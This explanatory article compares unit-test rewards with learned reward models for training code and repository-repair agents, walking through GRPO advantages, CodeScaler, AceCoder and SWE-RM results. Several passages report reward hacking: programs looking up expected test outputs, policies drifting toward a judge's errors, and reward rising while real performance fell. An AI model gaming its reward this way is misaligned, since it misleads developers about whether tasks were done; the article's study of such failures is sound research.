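# When learned reward models train language models better than tests and answer checkers

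## What are execution signals and learned reward models, and how does a language model learn from them?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly scored outputs more likely. For language models that write code or solve mathematics problems, developers usually base the reward on a mechanical check of whether the program passes its tests or the final answer matches the key. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The alternative is a reward model, a neural network that scores the output without running anything.

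Developers often train a reward model to predict the result of a mechanical check, such as running a program against tests. Some of its predictions are wrong, but in some experiments training on its scores has produced a better language model than training on the check itself. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted programs by running them against tests, trained a reward model on the sorted programs, and then used its scores in place of the tests to train a language model. Over four programming benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on test results got an average of 37.01% of its attempts right, and the same starting model trained on the reward model's scores got 38.56%. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 39.12% with test results and 43.35% with the reward model. The benchmarks also grade by running tests, so the reward model led to better test performance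 than training on the tests did. Two older reward models in the same experiment did worse than the tests, so replacing tests with a neural network is not enough to explain the improvement.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy for a given task. Each round of training samples several rollouts for each task in a batch, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. The next round samples from the adjusted policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training its reasoning model, reports that each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, and that the first version of the model trained for 10,400 steps.

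Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the update down to one line:

change in θ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces output y when given task x. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. Ψ is a number for how good y was. The update makes y more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of Ψ scales the step. Ψ is usually the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than an average one. If Ψ were the raw reward, with 0 for failure and 1 for success, failed rollouts would contribute nothing to the update. Subtracting the average reward gives them a negative Ψ, so the update makes whatever they contain less likely.

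The reward normally arrives once, at the end of the rollout, and every token shares the same advantage. If a long solution goes wrong in its last line, training therefore lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in the correct steps. Common algorithms also limit how far the policy can move on a single batch, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### What a mechanical check establishes

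An execution signal is a reward that comes from running something, usually a compiler, unit tests or an answer checker. A compiler checks that a program is well formed in its language, but not whether it does its job. Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For mathematics, an answer checker uses fixed rules to extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with a reference answer. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the rules could find it. A match shows that the final answer agrees with the reference, but the checker doesn't examine the reasoning that led to it.

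The code for such a reward can be very short. An example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the candidate program and its tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or time runs out.

How strongly passing a test suite indicates that a program is correct depends on the suite. If every test of a median function uses a list of odd length, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle element will pass, even though it can give wrong answers on lists of even length. This is a false positive, a wrong output that the check accepts. A false negative is a right output that the check rejects, as when the answer key has 1/2, the solution ends in 0.5, and the checker compares characters. Tests produce false negatives too. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests taken from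 real software projects are often too specific to one way of fixing a fault, and sometimes have nothing to do with the fault. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also notes that a program can meet its functional requirements and still contain security flaws, run slowly, or be hard to read.

A mechanical reward can give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, although *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this did not lead to higher final performance than a pass/fail reward. A mechanical reward can also come from a static check, which inspects the code without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that rewarding programs for passing such a check was a strong alternative to tests in three of four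 models. So when a reward model beats pass/fail tests, a mechanical signal that takes less compute may be a fairer comparison than the tests.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 and that Zhu and colleagues used in their comparison. It estimates the average from the rollouts themselves. For each task it samples a group, and the advantage of a rollout with reward r is

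A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

An attempt moves the policy more when its outcome is rarer in its group. If one of eight attempts at a programming task passes, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. (The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it; dividing by seven gives advantages slightly smaller in magnitude.) If four of the eight pass, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If seven pass, the one failure gets about −2.65 and each success about +0.38.

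If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, and the computation spent on it is wasted. This happens even if seven of the failed programs are nonsense and the eighth has a single wrong comparison sign.

This is common on hard tasks. A policy that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and a policy that solves it one time in a hundred will do so about 92% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many rollouts it takes on average to collect at least one pass and one failure when the pass rate is p:

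expected rollouts = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

That comes to 3 at a pass rate of one half, about 10 at one in ten, and about 100 at one in a hundred. *DAPO* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to sample more tasks than the batch needs and discard those where every rollout passed or every rollout failed, so that every group left in the batch provides a training signal. The policy still learns nothing from the discarded tasks, including the problems it never solves.

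Dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the rewards and keeps only their relative positions within the group, which matters once a neural network supplies the rewards. According to Lambert, the division also creates a bias, because questions on which nearly all rollouts agree get larger advantages than they otherwise would. Some researchers skip the division for this reason, which makes the advantages in the one-in-eight example +0.875 and −0.125.

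### Two ways to build a learned judge

The most common reward model follows the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparison. Its builders take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for output y on task x. They train it on pairs of outputs for the same task, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻), by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

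where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is the model's estimated probability that y⁺ is the better of the two. When both outputs get the same score, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. A lead of two points for the better output brings the loss down to about 0.13, and a lead of two points for the worse one raises it to about 2.13. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 5 has no meaning until something sets it beside another score.

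For chat assistants, the pairs usually come from people's preferences. For code, Zhu and colleagues built them from test results, pairing a program that passed every test with a worse one that failed at least one test. The programs were rollouts from an earlier RLVR run, so they ranged from poor early attempts to good late ones. They also added programs written for a different problem as further bad examples.

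The other common design turns judging into a question with a one-word answer. Shum and colleagues gave a language model the full record of an attempt to repair a piece of software and trained it to answer YES if the repair worked and NO if it did not. The score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

A model that puts probability 0.6 on YES and 0.2 on NO gives a score of 0.75. Each attempt gets its own label, so no pairs are needed, and the score is easy to interpret as a probability of success. The labels again came from running tests, here chosen to fail on the faulty software and pass on the repaired version.

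A developer can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to grade. DeepSeek did this when preparing examples for a later, supervised stage of R1's training, giving its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 both the reference answer and the answer to be judged. The phrase "learned judge" covers all of these. In most experiments that compare a learned judge with an execution signal, execution supplied the judge's training labels. Such a judge has no independent source of truth about which programs work. Anything it adds must come from how it generalises, whether through patterns shared across thousands of labelled outputs, what its underlying language model had already learned about code, or the graded form of its scores.

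*VAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, contrasts a mechanical verifier's score of 0 or 1 with a typical reward model's continuous score, which might run from −4 to 4. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is the same, usually zero, for nearly every rollout, and dense when it separates rollouts that a pass/fail check treats alike. If a learned judge scores seven of the eight failed programs from the earlier example at 0.1 and the near miss at 0.3, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The near miss then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

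Those are the same advantages that the group with one passing program received, so GRPO updates the policy as strongly for a gap of 0.2 between two wrong programs as it would for a real success. If the higher-scoring program is in fact closer to working, the policy learns something from a task that would otherwise have taught it nothing. But if the judge gave it a higher score for its tidy comments, the update moves the policy just as far towards writing tidy comments. Reward variance, which measures how widely rewards spread over the outputs a policy is likely to produce, therefore affects learning separately from the reward's accuracy.

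### Measuring a judge

The standard measure of how well a judge separates correct outputs from incorrect ones is the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct output higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zhu and colleagues' reward model reached 0.879 on rollouts from a training run, so it scored the incorrect output higher in about one pair in eight. In such figures, "correct" means "passed the tests", so when a test is faulty and the judge is right, the disagreement lowers the judge's AUC.

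AUC can also overstate how useful a judge is for GRPO. If the pairs mix different tasks, a judge can score well by recognising which tasks are easy, while GRPO depends on it to tell apart several attempts at the same task. More directly, Zhu and colleagues found that the top-scoring rollout in a group was correct about 80% of the time.

Calibration is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches the fraction of outputs with that score that are correct. Shum and colleagues give the example of a judge that assigns 0.9 to a set of outputs when only 60% of them are correct. Halving every score from a well-calibrated judge ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Uniform halving would do no harm within a GRPO group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Uneven errors, such as inflated scores for one kind of wrong answer, do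 cause harm. Scale also matters in a hybrid reward, which combines an execution signal with a learned score, because it determines how much the learned score counts relative to the test result.

Both measures evaluate a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but the outputs change during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. It can happen with tests, for instance when a program looks up the expected outputs of known tests instead of computing them. With a learned judge, the policy can drift towards any systematic error in the scores. DeepSeek observed the reward rising during one training run while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The judge in that run was a model of helpfulness and was never meant to measure whether code works, so the case is weak evidence about judges trained on test results. DeepSeek still did not use neural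 reward models when training on reasoning tasks, citing their susceptibility to hacking in large-scale training and the resources needed to retrain them.

### Three meanings of "better"

A claim that one reward beats another can refer to the final score on held-out tests, the speed of early progress, or the steadiness of training. Shum and colleagues found that the reward with the fastest early progress may not give the best final score. They trained the same policy on different rewards and measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks that each require fixing a real fault in a software project. A hybrid of tests and a learned judge reached a final score of 54.8%, against 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. When the judge supplied the whole reward, the policy improved faster at first than it did on tests, then levelled off at a weaker result, so a comparison stopped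 early would have ranked the judge above tests.

Two judges were about equally good at picking the best of many finished attempts, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points to the success rate. But their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. Training on the better-calibrated judge went smoothly, while training on the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

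## In which programming experiments did a learned reward model train better than unit tests?

Contest questions and short coding exercises allow the most direct comparison between learned reward models and unit tests. Each task fits in one prompt, the policy answers with one program, and researchers can grade every trained policy on the same held-out tests. Since 2024, learned reward models have trained better policies than unit tests in some of these comparisons and worse ones in others. The differences are often small enough that the details of each experiment matter.

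### DeepSeek's result of 2024

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early case in which a learned reward model trained better than unit tests. The team was training two open code models, with 16 billion and 236 billion parameters, and gathered about 40,000 programming and mathematics prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. Every programming prompt came with tests, but some had too few to check all the required behaviour, so the team thought the pass/fail results would make a noisy reward. They instead trained a reward model on those results and used its scores with GRPO, expecting it to be more robust than the raw results and to generalise better.

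The team compared the reward model with unit tests on two in-house sets of problems, one in Chinese, from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The reward model clearly worked better, and the team used it in all later experiments.

The published evidence for this is one chart of results on private problems. It doesn't show whether a second pair of runs would come out the same way, or how the two policies would compare on public benchmarks. It also doesn't test DeepSeek's explanation. The policy may have benefited from the reward model's graded scores even if the reward model corrected no faulty verdicts. Adding tests to the thin suites and checking whether the lead shrank would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. DeepSeek went back to rule-based rewards for the reasoning tasks in R1 the following year.

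### AceCoder and its invented tests

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, reported results for both a learned reward model and unit tests. They started from about 124,000 existing coding questions, many of them too loosely worded to test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question in a standard format and generated about 20 tests for it. Many of the tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solve each question, and they threw out every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 89,422 questions with about 16 tests each. A wrong test could survive this filter if the solution contained the same mistake.

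The preference pairs came from 16 programs per question, sampled from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The better program in each pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, so it could still fail a few. The worse program had to pass at least some tests, but its pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points lower. Training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 300,000 of these pairs took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

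The researchers then trained three policies twice each, once on the reward model's scores and once on pass/fail test results. They used the Reinforce++ algorithm and only the hardest quarter of the questions. Each average below covers nine scores from four families of coding benchmarks.

| Starting policy | Before training | Trained on tests | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
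| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 |

Training on the reward model gave a higher average score than training on tests in only one comparison, by 0.6 points. That lead comes entirely from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that counts twice in the average, once with its original tests and once with a larger set. Over the other seven scores, the test-trained policy is ahead by about 0.1 points. With the base model, training on tests scored 3.2 points higher, and training on the reward model lowered several scores on harder benchmarks below their starting values, which Zeng and colleagues say may be due to reward hacking.

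The same reward model was more useful for choosing among finished programs than for training. Using it to pick the best of 16 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average score from 55.2 to 57.6. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the reward model's scores added 0.1 points.

### Generating the tests instead of the score

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write both programs and unit tests, and rewarded programs for passing the tests it wrote. This method falls between a learned reward model and ordinary unit tests, because the reward still comes from running code but a neural network writes the tests.

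Their analysis explains why such a reward can work even if some of the tests are wrong. Suppose that a share p of the generated tests is correct, and that a correct program passes all of those and none of the others. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability a, and a wrong test with probability b. On each test, the correct program's expected lead over the wrong one is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

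As long as μ is above zero, the correct program will almost always score higher than the wrong ones if there are enough tests. If 80% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, μ is 0.46. A larger μ means fewer tests are needed, so Wang and colleagues trained the test writer to raise it, using ground-truth tests to decide which programs counted as correct.

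Training a base model with the generated tests as the reward produced gains competitive with those from ground-truth tests. Generated tests could therefore substitute for good tests where those are missing, but this result doesn't show that they train better.

### How the CodeScaler reward model was built

When Masud and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, they advised developers to base rewards for code on execution whenever tests were available, and to keep preference-based rewards for secondary goals such as the quality of the reasoning. A month later, Zhu and colleagues published CodeScaler, the main result on the other side. (The lead author is Xiao Zhu, not the Qihao Zhu of DeepSeek-Coder-V2.)

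The researchers began with DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems. Each problem has at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them, so these tests are better than AceCoder's invented ones. The training pairs came from the rollouts of a 250-step run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these problems, using the tests for the reward. The researchers discarded the rollouts from the first 100 steps and got 52,574 pairs from the rest, about a sixth as many as AceCoder used.

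The researchers made the reward model by training an existing one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the pairs for three passes. The existing model was a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters that already did well on benchmarks for reward models.

Zhu and colleagues ran everything on eight A100 GPUs and don't give a total for GPU time. The pairs came from a full test-trained run, so any comparison should include the computation for that run. A developer training a single policy could have used the same computation for a longer run with tests. Zhu and colleagues extended one CodeScaler run to 650 steps, and its accuracy kept rising, but they don't report a test-trained run of that length for comparison.

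Developers can reuse a trained reward model, and scoring programs with it is fast. In a separate experiment on choosing the best of eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems, scoring the programs took 146 seconds on one A100. Running eight generated tests per problem took 517 seconds, and writing those tests took another 979. The researchers' reported tenfold speedup includes the time spent writing tests. Judging by these times, the speedup would be about three and a half times if the tests already existed.

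### CodeScaler against tests

For the main comparison, the researchers trained policies with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on three sets of problems. Each run lasted 250 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The reward in the CodeScaler runs still included a small mechanical check, which gave zero to code that failed to parse.

DeepCoder was one of the three sets. The other two, KodCode and rStarCoder, contain synthetic problems with machine-generated tests. For KodCode, GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and its developers checked one against the other. For rStarCoder, a reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the output that most solutions produced became the expected answer.

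The scores are averages over four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and Codeforces, which all use contest problems, and MBPP.

| Training problems | Policy size | Before training | Trained on tests | Trained on CodeScaler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 | +1.55 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 | +4.23 |
| KodCode | 8B | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 | +1.72 |
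| KodCode | 14B | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 | +1.71 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 | +0.64 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 | +2.18 |

Training with CodeScaler produced a higher average score than training with tests in all six comparisons, and a higher score on 21 of the 24 individual benchmark results. The largest loss was on MBPP, where the 8B policy trained on rStarCoder scored 73.07 with CodeScaler and 75.79 with tests. But MBPP also had the largest gain in four of the six comparisons. For the 8B policy trained on DeepCoder, the largest gain was on Codeforces, which accounted for about half of CodeScaler's lead in average score.

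CodeScaler's 4.23-point lead is the largest margin in the table, partly because the 14B policy trained on DeepCoder's tests did poorly on MBPP. It scored 75.45, slightly below the 8B policy trained on the same tests and below both 14B policies trained on synthetic tests. The 14B policy trained with AceCoder's reward model scored almost six points higher on MBPP, although that reward model did worse than tests on average. Without MBPP, CodeScaler's lead falls to about 3.6 points, which is still the largest of the six margins.

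In the DeepCoder rows, the reward model scored new attempts at problems whose labelled solutions were in its training data. The KodCode and rStarCoder problems were not in that data, so the reward model's lead there shows that its training carries over to other problems. But its training labels came from DeepCoder's verified tests, while the tests it was compared with on KodCode and rStarCoder were machine-made. The better labels may account for some of the lead.

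For the 8B policy, changing the training problems also helped more than changing the reward. Switching from KodCode to DeepCoder, with tests as the reward in both cases, raised the average by 3.47 points, about twice the gain from replacing tests with CodeScaler on KodCode.

### The reward models that lost

Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on DeepCoder with two existing reward models, and both did worse than unit tests. With the Skywork model that CodeScaler started from, the 8B policy averaged 29.33, which was 7.68 points below the policy trained with tests, and the 14B policy finished 4.04 points below. With AceCoder's 7B reward model, the gaps were smaller, at 3.82 points for 8B and 0.95 for 14B. This comparison also independently evaluated AceCoder's reward model, using newer policies, another algorithm and better unit tests. The result agrees with that of Zeng and colleagues,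 who found that the reward model did worse than tests for two of their three policies.

All of these policies come from the Qwen family, which may affect how well tests work as a reward. Ouyang and colleagues studied four models, and Qwen2.5-Coder was the only one for which static checks did not do better than execution. It gained most from execution, which raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 88.4% to 91.5%. If Qwen3 behaves like the earlier Qwen2.5-Coder, the tests that CodeScaler outperformed were a strong mechanical reward.

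### Training without tests on 44,000 problems

A reward model can score attempts at problems that have no tests, so developers could train on far more problems. To try this, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to the 24,000 from DeepCoder, and trained the 8B policy on the mixture with CodeScaler. The average rose from 24.96 for the base model to 39.60, an improvement they say came without any test cases.

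Most of that improvement did not depend on the new problems. The policy trained with CodeScaler on the original 24,000 had already reached 38.56, a gain of 13.60 points. The 14.64 points break down as follows:

- 12.05 points from training on DeepCoder with ordinary tests
- 1.55 points from replacing the tests with CodeScaler
- 1.04 points from adding the 20,000 problems without tests

Only the last point or so of the gain is evidence about scaling beyond tests, and it was uneven: the Codeforces score rose by 2.57 points, while the CodeContests score fell by 0.31. The claim that no test cases were needed also applies only to the final run, because the reward model learned from programs that DeepCoder's tests had labelled.

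This experiment may have been too short to test the idea fairly. At 128 problems a step, a run of 250 steps draws 32,000 problems. If the run on the larger set used the standard 250 steps, it ended before the policy had seen all 44,000 problems once. A longer run might benefit more from the added problems, but it would need to be compared with an equally long run on the original 24,000.

### Could the margins be luck?

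CodeScaler's tables give one score per setting, with no error bars or repeated training runs. Each score is averaged over eight answers to each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, give an idea of how large those differences are. They trained Qwen3-8B on test results with GRPO under three seeds, and the scores on four programming benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The gap between two runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about one point on any one benchmark. For an average of four benchmarks, that standard deviation would be about half a point if the scores varied independently, and up to one point if they rose and fell together.

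CodeScaler's lead of 4.23 points is well outside that range. A lead of 1.55 is probably real, but a lead of 0.64 could easily be due to chance. The comparison is rough because Cao and He trained small adapter layers on a frozen model and used a partly different set of benchmarks.

CodeScaler won all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any one of the margins. If the two rewards were equally good and only run-to-run noise separated them, CodeScaler would win all six about once in 64 tries. But all six comparisons used the same reward model, so they can't show that another group following the same recipe would get an equally good one, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

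The nearest thing to one is Cao and He's own experiment, published in September 2026, though their method adds a learned critic to the tests and doesn't replace them. The critic is a language model that writes a short diagnosis of each program and then predicts whether it will pass. It trains alongside the policy, on the same rollouts. The policy's advantage becomes

A + 0.5 · ρ · S

where A is the usual advantage from the test results, S is the critic's score standardised in the same way, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group. A critic that agrees closely with the tests therefore gets more weight. If every program in a group fails, there is no correlation to compute, so the formula offers little for the hardest tasks. Where some programs pass, the critic can still separate better failures from worse ones.

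Over six programming benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 44.9 with tests alone and 48.3 with the full method. Some of the 3.4-point gain comes from using the critic after training to choose which programs to run and to guide further attempts. Removing the critic's term from the advantage lowered the average to 45.2. Replacing the critic with an ordinary reward model that gives only a score resulted in an average of 46.5. Adding a learned score to tests therefore raised the average by about 1.3 points, close to what CodeScaler gained for an 8B policy by replacing tests.

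### Database queries

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query in SQL. The usual test runs the query and checks that it returns the same result as a reference query. A wrong query can pass this test by coincidence. If nobody in the database is exactly 34, a query for people over 34 returns the same rows as a query for people aged 34 or more. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) identifies such coincidences as one of two systematic faults in rewards based on query results.

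Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Reward-SQL*, ranked six rewards by how well the policies trained on them performed. Two versions of their own method came first and second. The method turns the generated query and the reference query into graphs and uses a neural network to measure how far apart they are. The winning version also gave credit for correct intermediate steps. The execution reward came third, a rule-based comparison of query structure came fourth, and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on execution results came fifth.

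A learned judge outperformed execution here, but it had the reference query to compare against. A reward model like CodeScaler receives only the task and the attempt as input, and the reward model of that kind in Weng and colleagues' ranking ranked below execution.

Other text-to-SQL work is divided. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) used a simple execution reward: 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a query that only runs, and 0 for anything else. It found this reward sufficient and preferable to more elaborate designs. *Reward-SQL* (2025) trained an 8B policy with a reward model that scores the steps of a query, and reached 70.3% on BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. It also used the reward model to choose among finished queries, so the score doesn't isolate the effect on training.

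### What the winning judges had in common

The winning reward models had all learned from mechanical labels, mostly the results of running programs. AceCoder's reward model and the one that came fifth in text-to-SQL had also learned from such results but did not win, so execution labels alone are not enough. In the better-documented programming experiments, the winners, CodeScaler and Cao and He's critic, had also trained on programs similar to those they later scored.

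The best evidence on this comes from adding CodeScaler's components one at a time. The 8B policy scored 29.33 on DeepCoder when trained with the original Skywork reward model. Adding CodeScaler's handling of malformed code raised the score to 32.0, and further training the reward model on the 52,574 pairs raised it to 38.56. The pairs therefore account for about 6.6 of the 9.2 points gained. Without them, the policy would have scored about five points lower than it did when trained with tests.

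Label quality seems to be part of the reason. AceCoder's labels came from synthetic tests, and the program labeled as better could still fail some of them. CodeScaler's labels came from verified tests, and the better program had to pass them all. When Zhu and colleagues built variants of CodeScaler using synthetic tests or partly correct programs, the policies trained with those variants did worse on most benchmarks.

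Training the reward model on the policy's own kind of output also seems to help. CodeScaler's training pairs came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so they contained the mistakes such a policy makes. Cao and He got an average of 48.3 when they trained the critic and the policy together, and 46.2 when they trained the critic first.

A close match between the reward model's training data and the policy can't make up for weaker labels, though. AceCoder's pairs came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and tests still beat its reward model when that Qwen model was the policy. The match doesn't have to be exact, either. CodeScaler learned from an 8B policy's rollouts and had its largest lead with a 14B policy. DeepSeek's 2024 reward model fits the pattern least well, because the team trained it on results from tests they considered too limited to use directly.

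## Does the advantage hold for agents that repair whole repositories?

A language model answers a contest problem with one program, while a software engineering agent works in a loop. The agent is a language model that receives a bug report and a copy of a project's code repository, issues commands to search, edit and run the code, sees the output of each command, and finally submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The whole sequence of steps is called a rollout. Learned judges have helped to train such agents, mainly when researchers used them alongside tests. When a judge replaced the tests, the best results have been about as good as those from training with tests.

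### Why tests are a harder signal here

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a training run whose 9,600 rollouts averaged about 47 steps. The final tests produce one result for the whole rollout, so an agent that finds the right file and fixes most of the fault but misses one case gets the same reward as an agent that never opens the file.

Running a project's tests also requires the right versions of everything the project depends on. Developers usually pack these into a Docker image, a self-contained copy of the software environment. According to *CodeGrep* (2026), each image for SWE-bench takes up 1 to 3 gigabytes, and thousands of them need terabytes of disk. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, started with more than 1,000 repositories, but only 77 remained after they required each one to build in Docker and have tests that run. Once an environment exists,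 running the tests is quick. In the run that Cui and colleagues timed, the final tests took about 9 seconds per rollout, while generating the agent's output took 327. Replacing tests with a judge therefore helps mostly by avoiding the need to set up and store environments.

The tests often match the task poorly. They usually come from the project developers' own bug fix, and the agent never sees them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a sound fix fails if it has no function of that name. In another example, the developers' change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

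OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, even though experts had screened every task before the benchmark was released. Automated pipelines produce most of the tasks that agents train on, and Shum and colleagues say that nobody has checked the quality of the tests in those tasks.

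### The SWE-RM judge

Shum and colleagues built their judge, SWE-RM, from an open Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its input is the whole rollout, with every command and output, followed by the patch. This input can run to 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the judge could have scored only 12.5% of the rollouts in their evaluation.

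To collect training data, the researchers ran agents based on two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from about 170 repositories. They gathered more than 400,000 rollouts, of which about 100,000 were usable, and labelled them by running the repositories' tests. They dropped any task that no attempt had passed, because its tests might be unfair. This filter does not remove tests that reject only some of the correct fixes.

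The finished judge had an AUC of 0.783 on rollouts from the smaller Qwen3-Coder model. This is lower than CodeScaler's AUC on short programs, but the two tasks are of different kinds.

### How the hybrid reward works

The hybrid reward starts from the test result and adds the judge's score s, which lies between 0 and 1:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
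- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

Every passing patch gets a higher reward than every failed patch, except that a passing patch with a score of 0 and a failed patch with a score of 1 both get a reward of 1. The scores also distinguish between attempts at a task when all of them fail.

A hybrid reward that ranks passes above failures can still reinforce a failed attempt. Suppose that one of four attempts passes with a score of 0.2, one failure scores 0.9, and the other two failures each score 0.1. The rewards are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which give advantages of about +1.28, +0.67, −0.98 and −0.98, so the high-scoring failure becomes more likely. With tests alone, the pass would get +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Reinforcing the failure helps if the tests wrongly rejected a good patch, or if the attempt came close. If the judge is wrong, the policy learns from a bad patch.

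### What the hybrid reward achieved

The researchers started with the same Qwen3 base model as the judge, trained it on agent rollouts with supervised learning, and then trained the resulting policy with reinforcement learning. They ran 16 rollouts of up to 100 steps for each problem. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages as GRPO does but limits each update over the whole rollout.

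On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the hybrid reward scored 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. Training with the judge alone brought faster gains at first but levelled off at a lower score, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores. They also tested the models on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and on three other software-repair benchmarks.

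| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A weaker judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid scored highest on all four benchmarks, 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone. SWE-RM alone was within half a point of tests on the three repair benchmarks and 1.3 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. CodeScaler had beaten tests by replacing them, but here the clear gain came from combining the reward model with tests. This result fits the advice of Masud and colleagues to put tests first.

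The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified comes from one attempt per task, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated each of their own policies three times on this benchmark and got standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points. A three-point gap is probably more than evaluation noise, but part of it could come from a lucky training run. The four other benchmarks can't rule that out, because they test the same trained policies.

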